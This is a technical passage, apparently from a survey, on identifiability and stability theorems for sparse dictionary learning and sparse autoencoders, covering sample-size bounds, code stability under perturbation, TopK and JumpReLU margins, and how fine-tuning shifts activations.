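With k = 1 the whole proof is short. The data need only one activation per atom, hᵢ = cᵢaᵢ, and C₁ is 1/min|cᵢ|. The rival also uses a single atom for each activation. Call it bₚ, where p depends on i, and its coefficient tᵢ. Then

‖cᵢaᵢ − tᵢbₚ‖ ≤ ε.

The coefficient tᵢ cannot be zero, because cᵢaᵢ is longer than ε. Now suppose that two atoms aᵢ and aⱼ both have the same partner b. Multiply the difference for i by tⱼ and the one for j by tᵢ, then subtract. The terms in b cancel, which leaves

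‖tⱼcᵢaᵢ − tᵢcⱼaⱼ‖ ≤ (|tᵢ| + |tⱼ|)ε.

The left side is at least L₂(A) · (|tᵢ| + |tⱼ|) · min|c| by the definition of L₂. So ε would have to be at least L₂(A)/C₁, but the theorem assumes it is smaller. Every atom therefore has its own partner, and dividing the first inequality by |cᵢ| shows that the partner, suitably scaled, is within C₁ε of the atom.

An example from Garfinkle and Hillar shows why ε needs this limit. The atoms are perpendicular and have length one, and there is one activation equal to each atom. A rival dictionary replaces a₁ with the zero vector and a₂ with the midpoint (a₁ + a₂)/2, and keeps the other atoms. The midpoint reconstructs each of the first two activations with an error of 1/√2, which is exactly the limit the theorem excludes, since L₂ = 1/√2 and C₁ = 1. The rival merges two features into one atom, yet with 768 atoms its FVU would be only 0.0013, because it reconstructs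 the other 766 activations perfectly. A low average error is therefore not enough to satisfy the theorem, which limits the error on every activation.

### What the constant depends on

For larger k, the constant is

C₁ = (r + 1) · (length of the longest atom) / ((1 − ξ) · ℓ).

The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the angles between the subspaces of different supports. It is close to 1 if some of these subspaces meet at a very shallow angle, because a slight tilt of one can then move their intersection a long way. The number ℓ measures how well spread out the activations on each support are. It is the smallest value of Lₖ over all choices of k activations on one support, with those activations treated as atoms. If some k activations on the same support are nearly dependent, ℓ is close to zero.

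This makes C₁ very large even for small problems. With 100 atoms of length one and k = 2, the theorem requires at least 4,951 codes on each support. The activations for each support lie in one plane, so two of them must point along lines less than 0.00064 radians apart, which puts ℓ below 0.00032 times the length of the longest activation. Since r is at least 2, the permitted error ε is less than 0.01 percent of that length, and no SAE reconstructs every activation that precisely.

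The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales with ε than for estimating its size. The distance between the dictionaries grows at most in proportion to ε, which Garfinkle and Hillar describe as essentially the best possible scaling. They also note that C₁ can be computed in principle, but that no efficient general method is known.

### Dictionaries that are too large

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so people choose the size of an SAE largely by budget. If B has more atoms than A, the theorem still guarantees that it contains close copies of at least

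m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the original atoms, as long as this number is positive. The number of codes required on each support also rises, from (k − 1) · C(m, k) to (k − 1) · C(m′, k).

The value of r determines how many more atoms B can have than A before the guarantee becomes empty. For 4,096 atoms around a circle with k = 40, each extra atom in B reduces the number of guaranteed atoms by 39, so ten extra atoms leave 3,706 guaranteed and 106 leave none. If the same atoms form a 64-by-64 grid with k = 64, each extra atom reduces the number by only one, so B can be almost twice as large as A before the guarantee becomes empty.

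### How much data the theorems require

The smallest total that Garfinkle and Hillar state for general k comes from the circle and is m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m activations. C(m, k) is the number of possible supports, which is about 3 × 10⁹⁶ for the Pythia-160M dictionary, with m = 4,096 and k = 40.

| Result | Activations required | For m = 4,096 and k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
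| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, fixed codes for every A | k · C(m, k)² | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

The last figure is about 10⁹³ times the number of tokens Nelson and colleagues used to train their SAEs, which was about 5 × 10⁸. Garfinkle and Hillar require only 4,096 different supports, but each must occur about 10⁹⁸ times because a rival dictionary's codes could be spread across every possible support.

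The number of activations required falls sharply if the rival uses fewer supports. In the extreme case where the true codes and the rival's codes each use only 4,096 supports, the pigeonhole argument requires about 6.5 × 10⁸ activations, close to the size of a real training run. Text almost certainly produces far more than 4,096 supports.

Garfinkle and Hillar also reply that their guaranteed sample size relies on the pigeonhole principle, which covers even the worst possible alternative dictionary. In practice, k codes are likely to share a support well before the sample size guarantees it, just as two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. In their simulations with small hypergraphs, the probability of success approached one at a small fraction of the guaranteed sample size. Hillar and Sommer likewise note that published experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require.

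It is unclear how much this helps at k = 40, where 40 codes have to coincide. If a rival dictionary's codes were spread uniformly at random over all supports, a shared support would become likely at about 2 × 10⁹⁵ codes per support of A, instead of 10⁹⁸. The codes of a dictionary that fits the data well would not be spread this way, so far fewer may be enough. All these conditions are sufficient, and Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how many activations are necessary.

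### Finding the dictionary

A uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has found a good solution. Finding one is a non-convex problem, and training can stop at a dictionary that is far from the true one even though no small change improves it. For square dictionaries, Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that looks for the sparsest combinations of the rows of X by solving a series of linear programs. It provably recovers A from O(d² log² d) activations if each code has O(√d) non-zero coefficients.

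Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, study dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Their cost for a dictionary D with atoms of length one is the average over the data of

min over z of ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This objective resembles the loss of a ReLU SAE, except that an exact minimisation replaces the encoder. The proof assumes that the k active atoms are a uniformly random set, that the coefficients are uncorrelated and not too small, and that the noise is bounded. Under these assumptions, the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the true dictionary A than at A itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. The distance from this minimum to A shrinks in proportion to λ, although noise limits how small λ can be.

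The theorem has three main conditions on the dictionary and its codes:

- The cumulative coherence for k atoms is at most 1/4. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions at the lowest possible coherence, this allows k up to 7. For random atoms it typically allows only k = 1.
- k is at most m/(16(‖A‖ + 1)²), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. For a dictionary of that shape, k can be at most 23.
- A ratio that describes the coefficient distribution, and is never above 1, exceeds 84(‖A‖ + 1) · (k/m) · ‖AᵀA − I‖ / (1 − 2μₖ). Here μₖ is the cumulative coherence, and ‖AᵀA − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of atoms.

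For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the last expression is at least 9k, so no coefficients can satisfy the condition, even with k = 1. At the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, the condition could be satisfied only if d were above roughly 63,000. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that part of this restriction comes from their use of coherence, and suggest that an argument based on the RIP could allow larger k and more atoms.

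The result assumes on the order of d · m³ activations, a more realistic number than in the uniqueness theorems. For this dictionary, that is 5 × 10¹³, ignoring an unspecified constant factor, or about 100,000 times the data in Nelson and colleagues' run. The result also tolerates outliers that do not follow the sparse model if their total squared length is small. In the basic version, the limit for 4,096 atoms is below about 1.4 millionths of the total squared length of the ordinary codes. For dictionaries whose atoms span the whole space, a finer argument gives a limit that does not tighten as the required precision increases.

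The theorem doesn't rule out other local minima far from A, and training might reach one of those. Gribonval and colleagues list several efficient algorithms by others that avoid this by first clustering the data to find a good starting point. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm works for overcomplete dictionaries without noise, but the k it allows grows no faster than d^(1/9), which is about 2 at d = 768.

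### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues point out that practical identifiability theory exists only for exact solutions of the sparse coding problem, whereas SAE encoders find approximate ones. Several recent papers therefore analyse the SAE itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two of these analyses as analogues of older dictionary learning results, because they too rely on specific assumptions about the data.

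*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the true features are the unique optimum of the SAE loss as the data become extremely sparse. In that limit, almost every activation contains at most one feature, much like the one-atom case above. The proof also requires that no two features have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this condition, or 1,536 at d = 768, so the result cannot cover a dictionary of 4,096 atoms at that dimension.

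*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of features to be unknown. Its definition of identifiability permits splitting, so a rival dictionary may replace a feature for punctuation with separate atoms for commas and full stops. The features are identifiable if the atoms of every admissible rival divide into separate groups, one for each feature, such that a non-negative combination of each group points in nearly the same direction as the feature. The paper's theorem guarantees this for exact data if each activation contains a bounded number of features, each feature has a substantial average coefficient when active, the features are nearly perpendicular, and no two features occur together too often. The proof uses a linear map that approximately undoes the mixing of features across the data, leaving the features themselves.

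This avoids the huge sample counts, partly because the rival dictionary must satisfy the same four conditions, whereas Garfinkle and Hillar allow any B of limited size. The limit on co-occurrence is also strict. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature must be far below 1/√m, which is 1.6 percent for 4,096 features. If 40 features are active at a time, the average share is already 39/4,095, or almost 1 percent, whatever the data. In synthetic tests with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, Chen and colleagues found that recovery fell sharply as the largest share approached 1/√m.

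They also prove that the features can be found by a training method that adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron is active on a target share of the data. Their proof fixes the bias, assumes Gaussian features, and makes the neurons' outputs so small that the neurons do not affect one another. Some neurons start out slightly closer to one feature than to the rest, and training amplifies that lead. If the SAE is wide enough, every feature has such a neuron, and a constant number of training steps aligns the neuron almost perfectly with its feature.

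For 384 features, three equally strong ones active at a time and a target share of 1 percent, the formula from Chen and colleagues requires a width of about 4 × 10⁸ neurons. Their experiments needed no more than three neurons per feature. They attribute the gap to the interaction between neurons, which the proof removes. In a real SAE, once one neuron has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, and the remaining error pushes other neurons towards different features.

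Rare features are harder to learn. When half of the synthetic features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the others, the method with a single target missed many more of the rare ones. A version that gives groups of neurons different targets still learned many of the rare features when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often as the others.

Chen and colleagues tested the grouped version on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using SAEs with about 66,000 neurons. They could not compare the result with true features, so they measured how well neurons matched across three random seeds. TopK was the least consistent. The SAE with the ReLU penalty was more consistent than the new method in three of four comparisons. The new method did better only among the 0.05 percent of neurons (about 33) with the highest peak activations.

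## How far does a sparse code move when the dictionary or the activation moves slightly?

If the dictionary is kept frozen when a network is fine-tuned, the codes change only because the activations do. Relearning the dictionary usually changes its atoms slightly as well, which can change an activation's code even if the activation stays the same. Theorems guarantee a stable code under small changes to either the activation or the dictionary, but the changes to the dictionary must be much smaller.

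### When the activation moves

An exact sparse code does not survive even a tiny error. If h = Az for a 40-sparse z in 768 dimensions, adding almost any small vector takes h out of every subspace that fewer than 768 atoms can span, so the sparsest exact code jumps from 40 atoms to 768. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, therefore looked for the sparsest code that reconstructs the activation to within a tolerance t, which must be at least the length ε of the error. If the true code z has k non-zero coefficients, and k is below the coherence limit (1 + 1/μ)/2, the new code ẑ satisfies

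‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ (ε + t) / √(1 − μ(2k − 1)).

The true code z has at most k non-zero coefficients and meets the tolerance, so the sparsest code ẑ that meets it also has at most k, and ẑ − z has at most 2k. The reconstructions Aẑ and Az are at most ε + t apart. By Gershgorin's theorem, A shortens a 2k-sparse vector by no more than the factor in the denominator, which gives the bound.

That denominator determines how much the bound amplifies an error. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions at the lowest possible coherence, the amplification factor is 1.02 with one active atom, 1.6 with ten and 4.2 with fifteen, which is the largest number of active atoms the coherence limit allows.

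Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, extended the result to every k below half the spark, replacing the denominator with σ₂ₖ. Here σₛ is the smallest singular value of any set of s atoms, or equivalently the smallest length of Az over s-sparse codes z of length one. For a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the smallest singular value is about 0.68, which would amplify errors by a factor of only 1.5 at k = 40. But the theorem uses the worst set of 80 atoms, whose smallest singular value may be much smaller.

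The same argument covers any two k-sparse codes, however an encoder arrived at them. Suppose one code misses h by a distance e, and another misses the shifted activation h + v by e′. The codes are then at most

(e + e′ + ‖v‖) / σ₂ₖ

apart. This limit does not go to zero as the shift v shrinks. An SAE with an FVU of 0.16 typically misses 40 percent of an activation's length, measured from the mean, so e and e′ together are far larger than a shift of one percent. The earlier example, in which a one-degree turn replaced the whole support, comes close to the limit. There each code missed the activation by 0.37, the shift was 0.017, and σ₂ for atoms 45 degrees apart is 0.54. The bound is 1.42 and the code moved by 1.31.

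Donoho and colleagues also proved bounds for practical algorithms. For basis pursuit, 4k − 1 replaces 2k − 1, so the bound covers at most seven active atoms in the example above. For orthogonal matching pursuit, the error is again proportional to the noise, but only if the smallest non-zero coefficient is large enough compared with the noise. The row argument used earlier for exact activations shows that this coefficient must exceed 2ε/(1 − μ(2k − 1)), which is 5.2 times the noise at k = 10. Then matching pursuit selects only atoms that belong to the true code. Basis pursuit has a similar guarantee, but the user must set its tolerance well above the real noise. In simulations, both algorithms performed much better than the bounds guarantee.

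### When the atoms move

Let A be the dictionary that generated an activation h = Az, and A + E the one used to encode it. After fine-tuning, A would be the network's new dictionary and A + E the frozen one. Since h = (A + E)z − Ez, the mismatch acts as noise of size ‖Ez‖. Herman and Needell (2010), in *Mixed Operators in Compressed Sensing*, point out that, unlike ordinary noise, this error grows with the signal, so a stronger signal doesn't help.

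Herman and Strohmer analysed this case for basis pursuit. They measure the change by εₛ, the largest singular value of E on any s atoms, divided by the same quantity for A. Their first theorem bounds the RIP constant of the changed dictionary:

δ̂ₛ ≤ (1 + δₛ)(1 + εₛ)² − 1.

It follows from the triangle inequality, ‖(A + E)z‖ ≤ ‖Az‖ + ‖Ez‖. The second theorem applies if this upper limit is still below √2 − 1 for sets of 2k atoms. For an exactly k-sparse code and no other noise, the code that basis pursuit returns is then within

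C₁ · √((1 + δₖ)/(1 − δₖ)) · εₖ · ‖h‖

of the true one, where

C₁ = 4√(1 + δ₂ₖ) · (1 + ε₂ₖ) / (1 − (√2 + 1) · [(1 + δ₂ₖ)(1 + ε₂ₖ)² − 1]).

In their example, δ₂ₖ is 0.1 and the dictionary changes by 5 percent. The RIP constant can then rise to 0.213, which would increase C₁ from 5.53 to 9.06. If εₖ is also 5 percent, the theorem's upper bound on the change in the code is about 53 percent of the code's length.

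The theorem also limits the size of the change. Even if the original atoms were perpendicular, ε₂ₖ would have to stay below about 19 percent. Herman and Needell proved a similar theorem for CoSaMP, a greedy algorithm that revises its support at each step. The limit in that theorem is about 5 percent, for sets of 4k atoms.

Herman and Strohmer's simulation gave much smaller errors. They drew random dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, added a random E, and used basis pursuit to recover random sparse codes, running 100 trials per setting. With ten active atoms, the average errors relative to the length of the code were as follows.

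| Change in the dictionary | Error in the code |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.0097 |
| 5 percent | 0.049 |
| 10 percent | 0.097 |

The code moved by about the same percentage as the dictionary. The theorem doesn't cover these dictionaries, because a typical set of 20 atoms has a δ of about 0.95, or 0.68 after the best rescaling. The change in the code therefore seems to stay proportional to the change in the dictionary well beyond the range of the proof, at least when E is random. A change that pushed the active atoms in a common direction could move the code more.

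Some of that error comes from the algorithm. Tang, Chen and Gu (2013), in *On the Performance Bound of Sparse Estimation with Sensing Matrix Perturbation*, derived a lower limit on the error of any unbiased method when every entry of the dictionary has an independent Gaussian error. Such errors act like noise whose variance in each dimension is proportional to ‖z‖². For ten atoms in 128 dimensions and a 5 percent change, their formula gives a minimum error of about 1.5 percent, roughly a third of basis pursuit's error. Herman and Strohmer suggest getting closer to this limit by using basis pursuit only to find the support, then fitting the coefficients by least squares.

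### Margins for the LASSO

These bounds limit how far the coefficients move, but a monitor that tracks one atom also depends on whether that atom switches on or off. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, answer this question for the LASSO, which minimises ½‖h − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the same objective as in Gribonval and colleagues' theorem.

Let r = h − Az be the part of the activation that the code does not reconstruct. At the minimum, |aᵢ · r| equals λ for every active atom and is at most λ for every inactive one. The margin of an inactive atom aⱼ is λ − |aⱼ · r|. If the margin is near zero, a small change to the dictionary or the activation can make the atom active.

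The theorem assumes that atoms and activations have length at most one. For activations this is only a choice of units, since dividing h and λ by the same number divides the code by it too. Let ε now be the largest singular value of the difference between the two dictionaries, and suppose that all but s atoms have a margin above τ. If

ε ≤ τ²λ/43,

those atoms are also inactive under the new dictionary, and the code moves by at most

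3ε√s / (λσₛ²).

Mehta and Gray call the largest permitted ε the permissible radius of perturbation, and σₛ² the s-incoherence. Both dictionaries must have an s-incoherence at least as large as the value used in the bound. Because s can be larger than the number of active atoms, the guarantee still holds when a few inactive atoms have tiny margins, though those atoms may become active.

Most of the proof goes into showing that the inactive atoms stay inactive:

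1. *The minimum losses are close.* The sum of absolute coefficients is at most 1/(2λ), since otherwise the code would have a higher loss than a code of all zeros. Using the old code with the new dictionary therefore changes the loss by an amount of order ε/λ.
2. *The reconstructions have similar lengths.* At the minimum, λ‖z‖₁ = r · Az, which makes the minimum loss equal to ½‖h‖² − ½‖Az‖². If the losses are close, the lengths are too.
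3. *The reconstructions themselves are close.* If they had similar lengths but different directions, averaging the two codes would push the loss below its minimum. This limits the squared distance between the reconstructions to order ε/λ, so the distance is of order √(ε/λ).
4. *Inactive atoms stay inactive.* The dot product aⱼ · r also changes by order √(ε/λ). An atom with margin τ stays inactive if this is small compared with τ, and squaring that condition gives a radius proportional to τ²λ.

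Both codes then use only the same s atoms, and the bound on the code follows from σₛ.

The first three steps do not use the margin, the sparsity or the incoherence. Mehta and Gray note that the reconstruction error is stable without these conditions, so a theorem about reconstruction can hold under much larger changes than one about codes. *Learning Bound for Parameter Transfer Learning* (Kumagai, 2016) gives constants for the first step. If no atom moves by more than 1 percent of its length and λ = 0.1, the minimum loss for an activation of length one changes by at most 0.0625, compared with a loss of 0.5 for an all-zero code.

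### How small the radii are

Mehta and Gray also prove a restricted version with a stronger conclusion. It requires that the code has s active atoms, that every active coefficient exceeds τ in absolute value, and that every inactive atom has a margin above τ. If

ε ≤ τσₛ² / ((s + σₛ²)/λ + √s + σₛ²),

the two supports are identical, and the code moves by at most (ε/σₛ²)(√s/λ + 1). This radius shrinks only in proportion to τ, whereas the general one shrinks with its square.

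Take λ = 0.1, s = 40, an s-incoherence of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, half the largest possible value.

| | General theorem | Restricted theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible radius | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest change in the code at that radius | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Guarantee for the support | All but 40 atoms stay inactive | Identical |

If only one atom moves, ε is the distance it moves, so even the restricted theorem lets it turn by only 0.0035 degrees. Storing the atoms in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, moves each one by roughly 0.15 percent of its length, about 25 times the radius that theorem allows. At these values, no realistic comparison between an old dictionary and a relearned one will meet the conditions of either theorem.

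These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorems don't establish whether codes change beyond the radius. The constant 43 and the square of τ come from a chain of worst-case inequalities. In Herman and Strohmer's simulation, a 5 percent change had a largest singular value of about 0.15, thousands of times these radii, and the codes moved by 5 percent. The simulation used a different algorithm and number of active atoms, but it shows that codes can be stable under much larger changes.

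Mehta and Gray wanted to bound how well a predictor trained on sparse codes generalises to new data. The small radius also matters little for this purpose, because they need the theorem only to replace a continuous range of dictionaries with a finite set of closely spaced ones. At the values above, their learning bound requires about 1.5 million training examples.

The largest singular value of a change can be much greater than the distance that any single atom moves. If all 4,096 atoms move by a distance ρ in the same direction, ε is 64ρ. Kumagai's theorem uses ρ directly, as the largest distance any atom moves, and its radius for activations of length at most one is

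ρ ≤ τ²λ/64.

The number of atoms no longer matters. In the example, each atom may move by 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 9 × 10⁻⁸ under Mehta and Gray's general theorem if all the atoms move together. The corresponding bound on the code is 4ρ√s/(λ(1 − sμ)), which depends on the coherence μ and requires s < 1/μ. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, s can be at most 30, so the bound does not apply at s = 40.

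Kumagai also proves that margins are large if the activations follow a sparse model with weak noise. For a margin of λ/2, his conditions require k times the coherence to be at most 1/13, which allows at most two active atoms in a dictionary of this shape. Realistic codes have more active atoms, so their margins have to be measured.

### The encoder gap

If the dictionary stays fixed and only the activation moves, the LASSO tolerates much larger changes. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, use Mehta and Gray's margin under the name encoder gap. It is the (s + 1)-th smallest value of λ − |aᵢ · r| over all atoms. If the gap is more than 2ν, shifting the activation by a distance of at most ν moves the code by at most

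ν / √(1 − δₛ).

With a gap of 0.05 and δₛ = 0.5, the activation can move by up to 2.5 percent of its length, and the code moves by at most 0.035. The allowed shift in the activation is about 4,000 times the radius in the general theorem for dictionaries.

This holds because the vector r is the point closest to h in a convex set, the set of all vectors whose dot product with every atom lies between −λ and λ. Moving h by ν moves the closest point in a convex set by at most ν. So aⱼ · r also changes by at most ν, and an inactive atom with a margin above ν stays inactive, which is half of what the lemma requires. The reconstruction h − r also moves by at most ν, and dividing by σₛ gives the bound on the code. The argument no longer works when the atoms move, because that changes the convex set.

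The gap cannot exceed λ, so the lemma does not cover shifts larger than λ/2. Raising λ increases the gaps but makes the reconstruction worse. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps for handwritten digits and small photographs encoded with learned dictionaries. They also cover the case where the activation and the dictionary both move, which requires a gap larger than 2ν plus a term proportional to √ε. A small change in the dictionary therefore requires a much larger gap than an equally small change in the activation.

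A small margin does not make the LASSO code jump, because an atom's coefficient starts from zero when the atom becomes active. The support can therefore change while the code barely moves. *LASSO reloaded* (2022) shows that a small enough shift in h or λ moves the code by at most a fixed multiple of the shift if the atoms with |aᵢ · r| = λ are linearly independent. These atoms can include inactive ones with a margin of zero. *Lipschitz stability of least-squares problems regularized by functions with C²-cone reducible conjugates* (2024) notes that this condition is also necessary for this kind of stability.

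### Margins for sparse autoencoders

SAE encoders do not solve an optimisation problem, so the LASSO theorems do not apply to them, but their margins are easy to derive. Shifting the activation by v changes uᵢ, the encoder's value for atom i before the zeroing rule, by wᵢ · v, where wᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix W. An inactive atom j overtakes an active atom i only if (wⱼ − wᵢ) · v is larger than uᵢ − uⱼ. A TopK support therefore stays the same if

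u₍ₖ₎ − u₍ₖ₊₁₎ > max ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖v‖,

where u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest entry of u and the maximum is over active atoms i and inactive atoms j. The exact distance to the nearest change of support is the smallest value of (uᵢ − uⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over the same pairs. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40 there are about 160,000 pairs, so anyone with the SAE can compute this distance for every activation.

A JumpReLU atom is selected independently of the others. It stays on the same side of its threshold θᵢ if |uᵢ − θᵢ| > ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖v‖. If it crosses, its coefficient jumps by θᵢ. The same applies to BatchTopK after training, because users then convert it into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all atoms, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes. During training, BatchTopK selects the largest coefficients across a batch of activations.

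Suppose a dictionary has three perpendicular atoms and the encoder returns the coordinates of the activation h = (3, 0.52, 0.50). With k = 2, TopK keeps the first two atoms. The gap between the second and third coordinates is 0.02 and ‖w₂ − w₃‖ is √2, so no shift shorter than 0.014 can change the support. Now suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by (0, −0.015, 0.015), which has length 0.021, or 0.7 percent of the length of h. The activation becomes (3, 0.505, 0.515), and TopK keeps the first and third atoms instead.

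| Encoder | Code before | Code after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | (3, 0.52, 0) | (3, 0, 0.515) | 0.73 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.51 | (3, 0.52, 0) | (3, 0, 0.515) | 0.73 |
| ReLU, offsets −0.5 | (2.5, 0.02, 0) | (2.5, 0.005, 0.015) | 0.021 |

The TopK and JumpReLU codes move by about 34 times the length of the shift, or 24 percent of their own length. The squared reconstruction error rises only from 2.6 to 2.7 percent of the squared length of h. The ReLU code moves only as far as the activation, although its support changes too. The LASSO with λ = 0.5 gives exactly the same codes as this ReLU encoder. This smoothness comes with shrinkage, which raises the reconstruction error to 7.9 percent.

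When every entry of u rises by the same amount, TopK keeps the same support because the order of the entries doesn't change, but many JumpReLU atoms may cross their thresholds at once. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related difference when random noise is added to u during training. Under TopK, the noise scrambled the selection of atoms and ruined the reconstruction, while in SAEs with learned thresholds it left the number of active atoms uncontrolled.

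### How crowded the cut-off is

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the TopK gap in SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 3,072 to 12,288 atoms. The share of inputs with a gap below 0.01 was 10 percent at k = 32, 27 percent at k = 64 and 54 percent at k = 128, and hardly depended on the number of atoms. A simple model in which the entries of u are independent draws from a normal distribution explains part of this pattern, since its expected gap is roughly proportional to 1/k and depends only weakly on the number of atoms. The measured share grows faster with k than this model predicts. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone favours larger values, where small gaps are more common.

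Huang and colleagues then compared texts with paraphrases, which shift the activation while keeping the meaning. Of the active atoms closest to the cut-off, 94.1 percent dropped out of the code, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it. One atom was 0.022 above the cut-off and ranked 128th, the last place that TopK with k = 128 keeps. After paraphrasing, it ranked 155th. These rates may not apply to light fine-tuning, since a paraphrase may well shift an activation more.

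Most of the code can stay the same even when the gap is narrow. At k = 128, one swap still leaves an IoU of 0.98, and the atoms that swap have the smallest coefficients in the code. The changes mainly affect rare atoms, which Huang and colleagues define as active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs. In their largest SAE, a rare atom that was active on the original text remained active on the paraphrase 58 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for atoms active on at least half of inputs.

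Gaps from different models are hard to compare because each SAE has its own scale for u. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74 percent of inputs had a gap below 0.01, yet rare atoms remained active 93 percent of the time. On Gemma 2 9B, about 19 percent of inputs had a gap below 0.01, and rare atoms remained active about 65 percent of the time.

Penalizing narrow gaps during training halved the share of inputs near the cut-off on GPT-2, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare atoms drop out more often. A second penalty trained the encoder to rank the atoms active on a text above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the share of rare atoms that remained active from 47 to 56 percent, while the share of inputs near the cut-off stayed at 54 percent.

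The direction of the shift probably explains why the second penalty could work without wider gaps. Two atoms swap only if the shift has a large enough component along wⱼ − wᵢ, and the TopK inequality covers the worst case, in which the whole shift points that way. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036, so a randomly directed shift would usually have to be about 28 times longer than the worst-case shift to swap a particular pair. Fine-tuning does not shift activations at random, so a realistic margin for a frozen SAE has to use the component of the actual shifts along wⱼ − wᵢ.

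## Which changes made by fine-tuning do the theorems cover?

The theorems concern activations and dictionary atoms, but fine-tuning changes weights, so applying the theorems requires a bound on how far a weight change can move the activations. This bound is easy to derive at the layer that changes, but it becomes far too loose to use after a few more layers.

### From weights to activations

A weight matrix M turns an input x into an output Mx. After fine-tuning the matrix is M + ΔM, and the input may have changed from x to x′ because earlier layers have new weights as well. The output shifts by

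(M + ΔM)x′ − Mx = ΔMx′ + M(x′ − x).

Here ΔMx′ comes from the update to this matrix, and M(x′ − x) is the shift from earlier layers multiplied by M. If nothing earlier has changed, the output shifts by ΔMx, whose length is at most the largest singular value of ΔM times the length of x.

If the inputs have sparse codes, with x = Az, the outputs are (MA)z before the update and (MA + ΔMA)z after it. At the matrix's output, the update therefore shifts the atom for feature i by ΔMaᵢ but does not change the codes. The codes can change once this shift reaches the nonlinear parts of the network, such as attention.

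LoRA restricts how the atoms can move. Its update is ΔM = GF, where F maps the input x to r numbers and G maps those numbers to a shift, so every shift lies in the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of G. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out that the update is also limited on the input side, because two inputs with the same Fx get the same shift, however else they differ.

With r = 1, all the atoms move along one line, which can shift an activation much more than separate movements of the same size. Suppose 40 perpendicular atoms are active with coefficient 1, so the activation has length √40 ≈ 6.3, and each atom moves by 5 percent of its length. If the atoms move in random directions, the activation shifts by about 0.32, or 5 percent of its length. If they all move in the same direction, it shifts by 2, or 32 percent. The random changes in Herman and Strohmer's simulation are therefore a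 poor model of a low-rank adapter.

The restriction to r dimensions applies only at the output of the adapted matrix. An adapter on a query matrix, for instance, changes which tokens attend to which, and this can shift the layer's output in many directions. Fine-tuning also usually adds adapters to every layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, each with two matrices that write to the residual stream, so rank-16 adapters on all of them could shift the stream in up to 832 of its 1,152 dimensions.

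### What later layers do to the shift

A function has a Lipschitz bound K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If f has a bound of L, a layer that adds f(x) to the residual stream has a bound of 1 + L, so with L = 1 each layer could up to double a shift in its input. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so fifteen such layers could multiply the shift by up to 32,768.

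For real transformers the product is even less informative. Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modifies the architecture and constrains the weights during training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39 percent accuracy of an ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Yet the layers of the model with the larger bound were far from the worst case, since its largest activation entry on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

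Measured shifts grow much more slowly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* updated all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The average cosine between old and new activations was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. If the old and new activations have the same length, they differ by about 9 percent of that length at layer 7 and 28 percent at layer 22. The relative shift roughly tripled over fifteen layers, even though each of those layers had also changed and added its own shift.

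The shift also spread over more directions by layer 22. Across four tasks, one direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the shift's variance at layer 7, while the largest share reported for any direction at layer 22 was 17 to 33 percent. The shift from a low-rank adapter in an early layer would probably spread in the same way, because the nonlinear layers after it change the same shift differently for different inputs.

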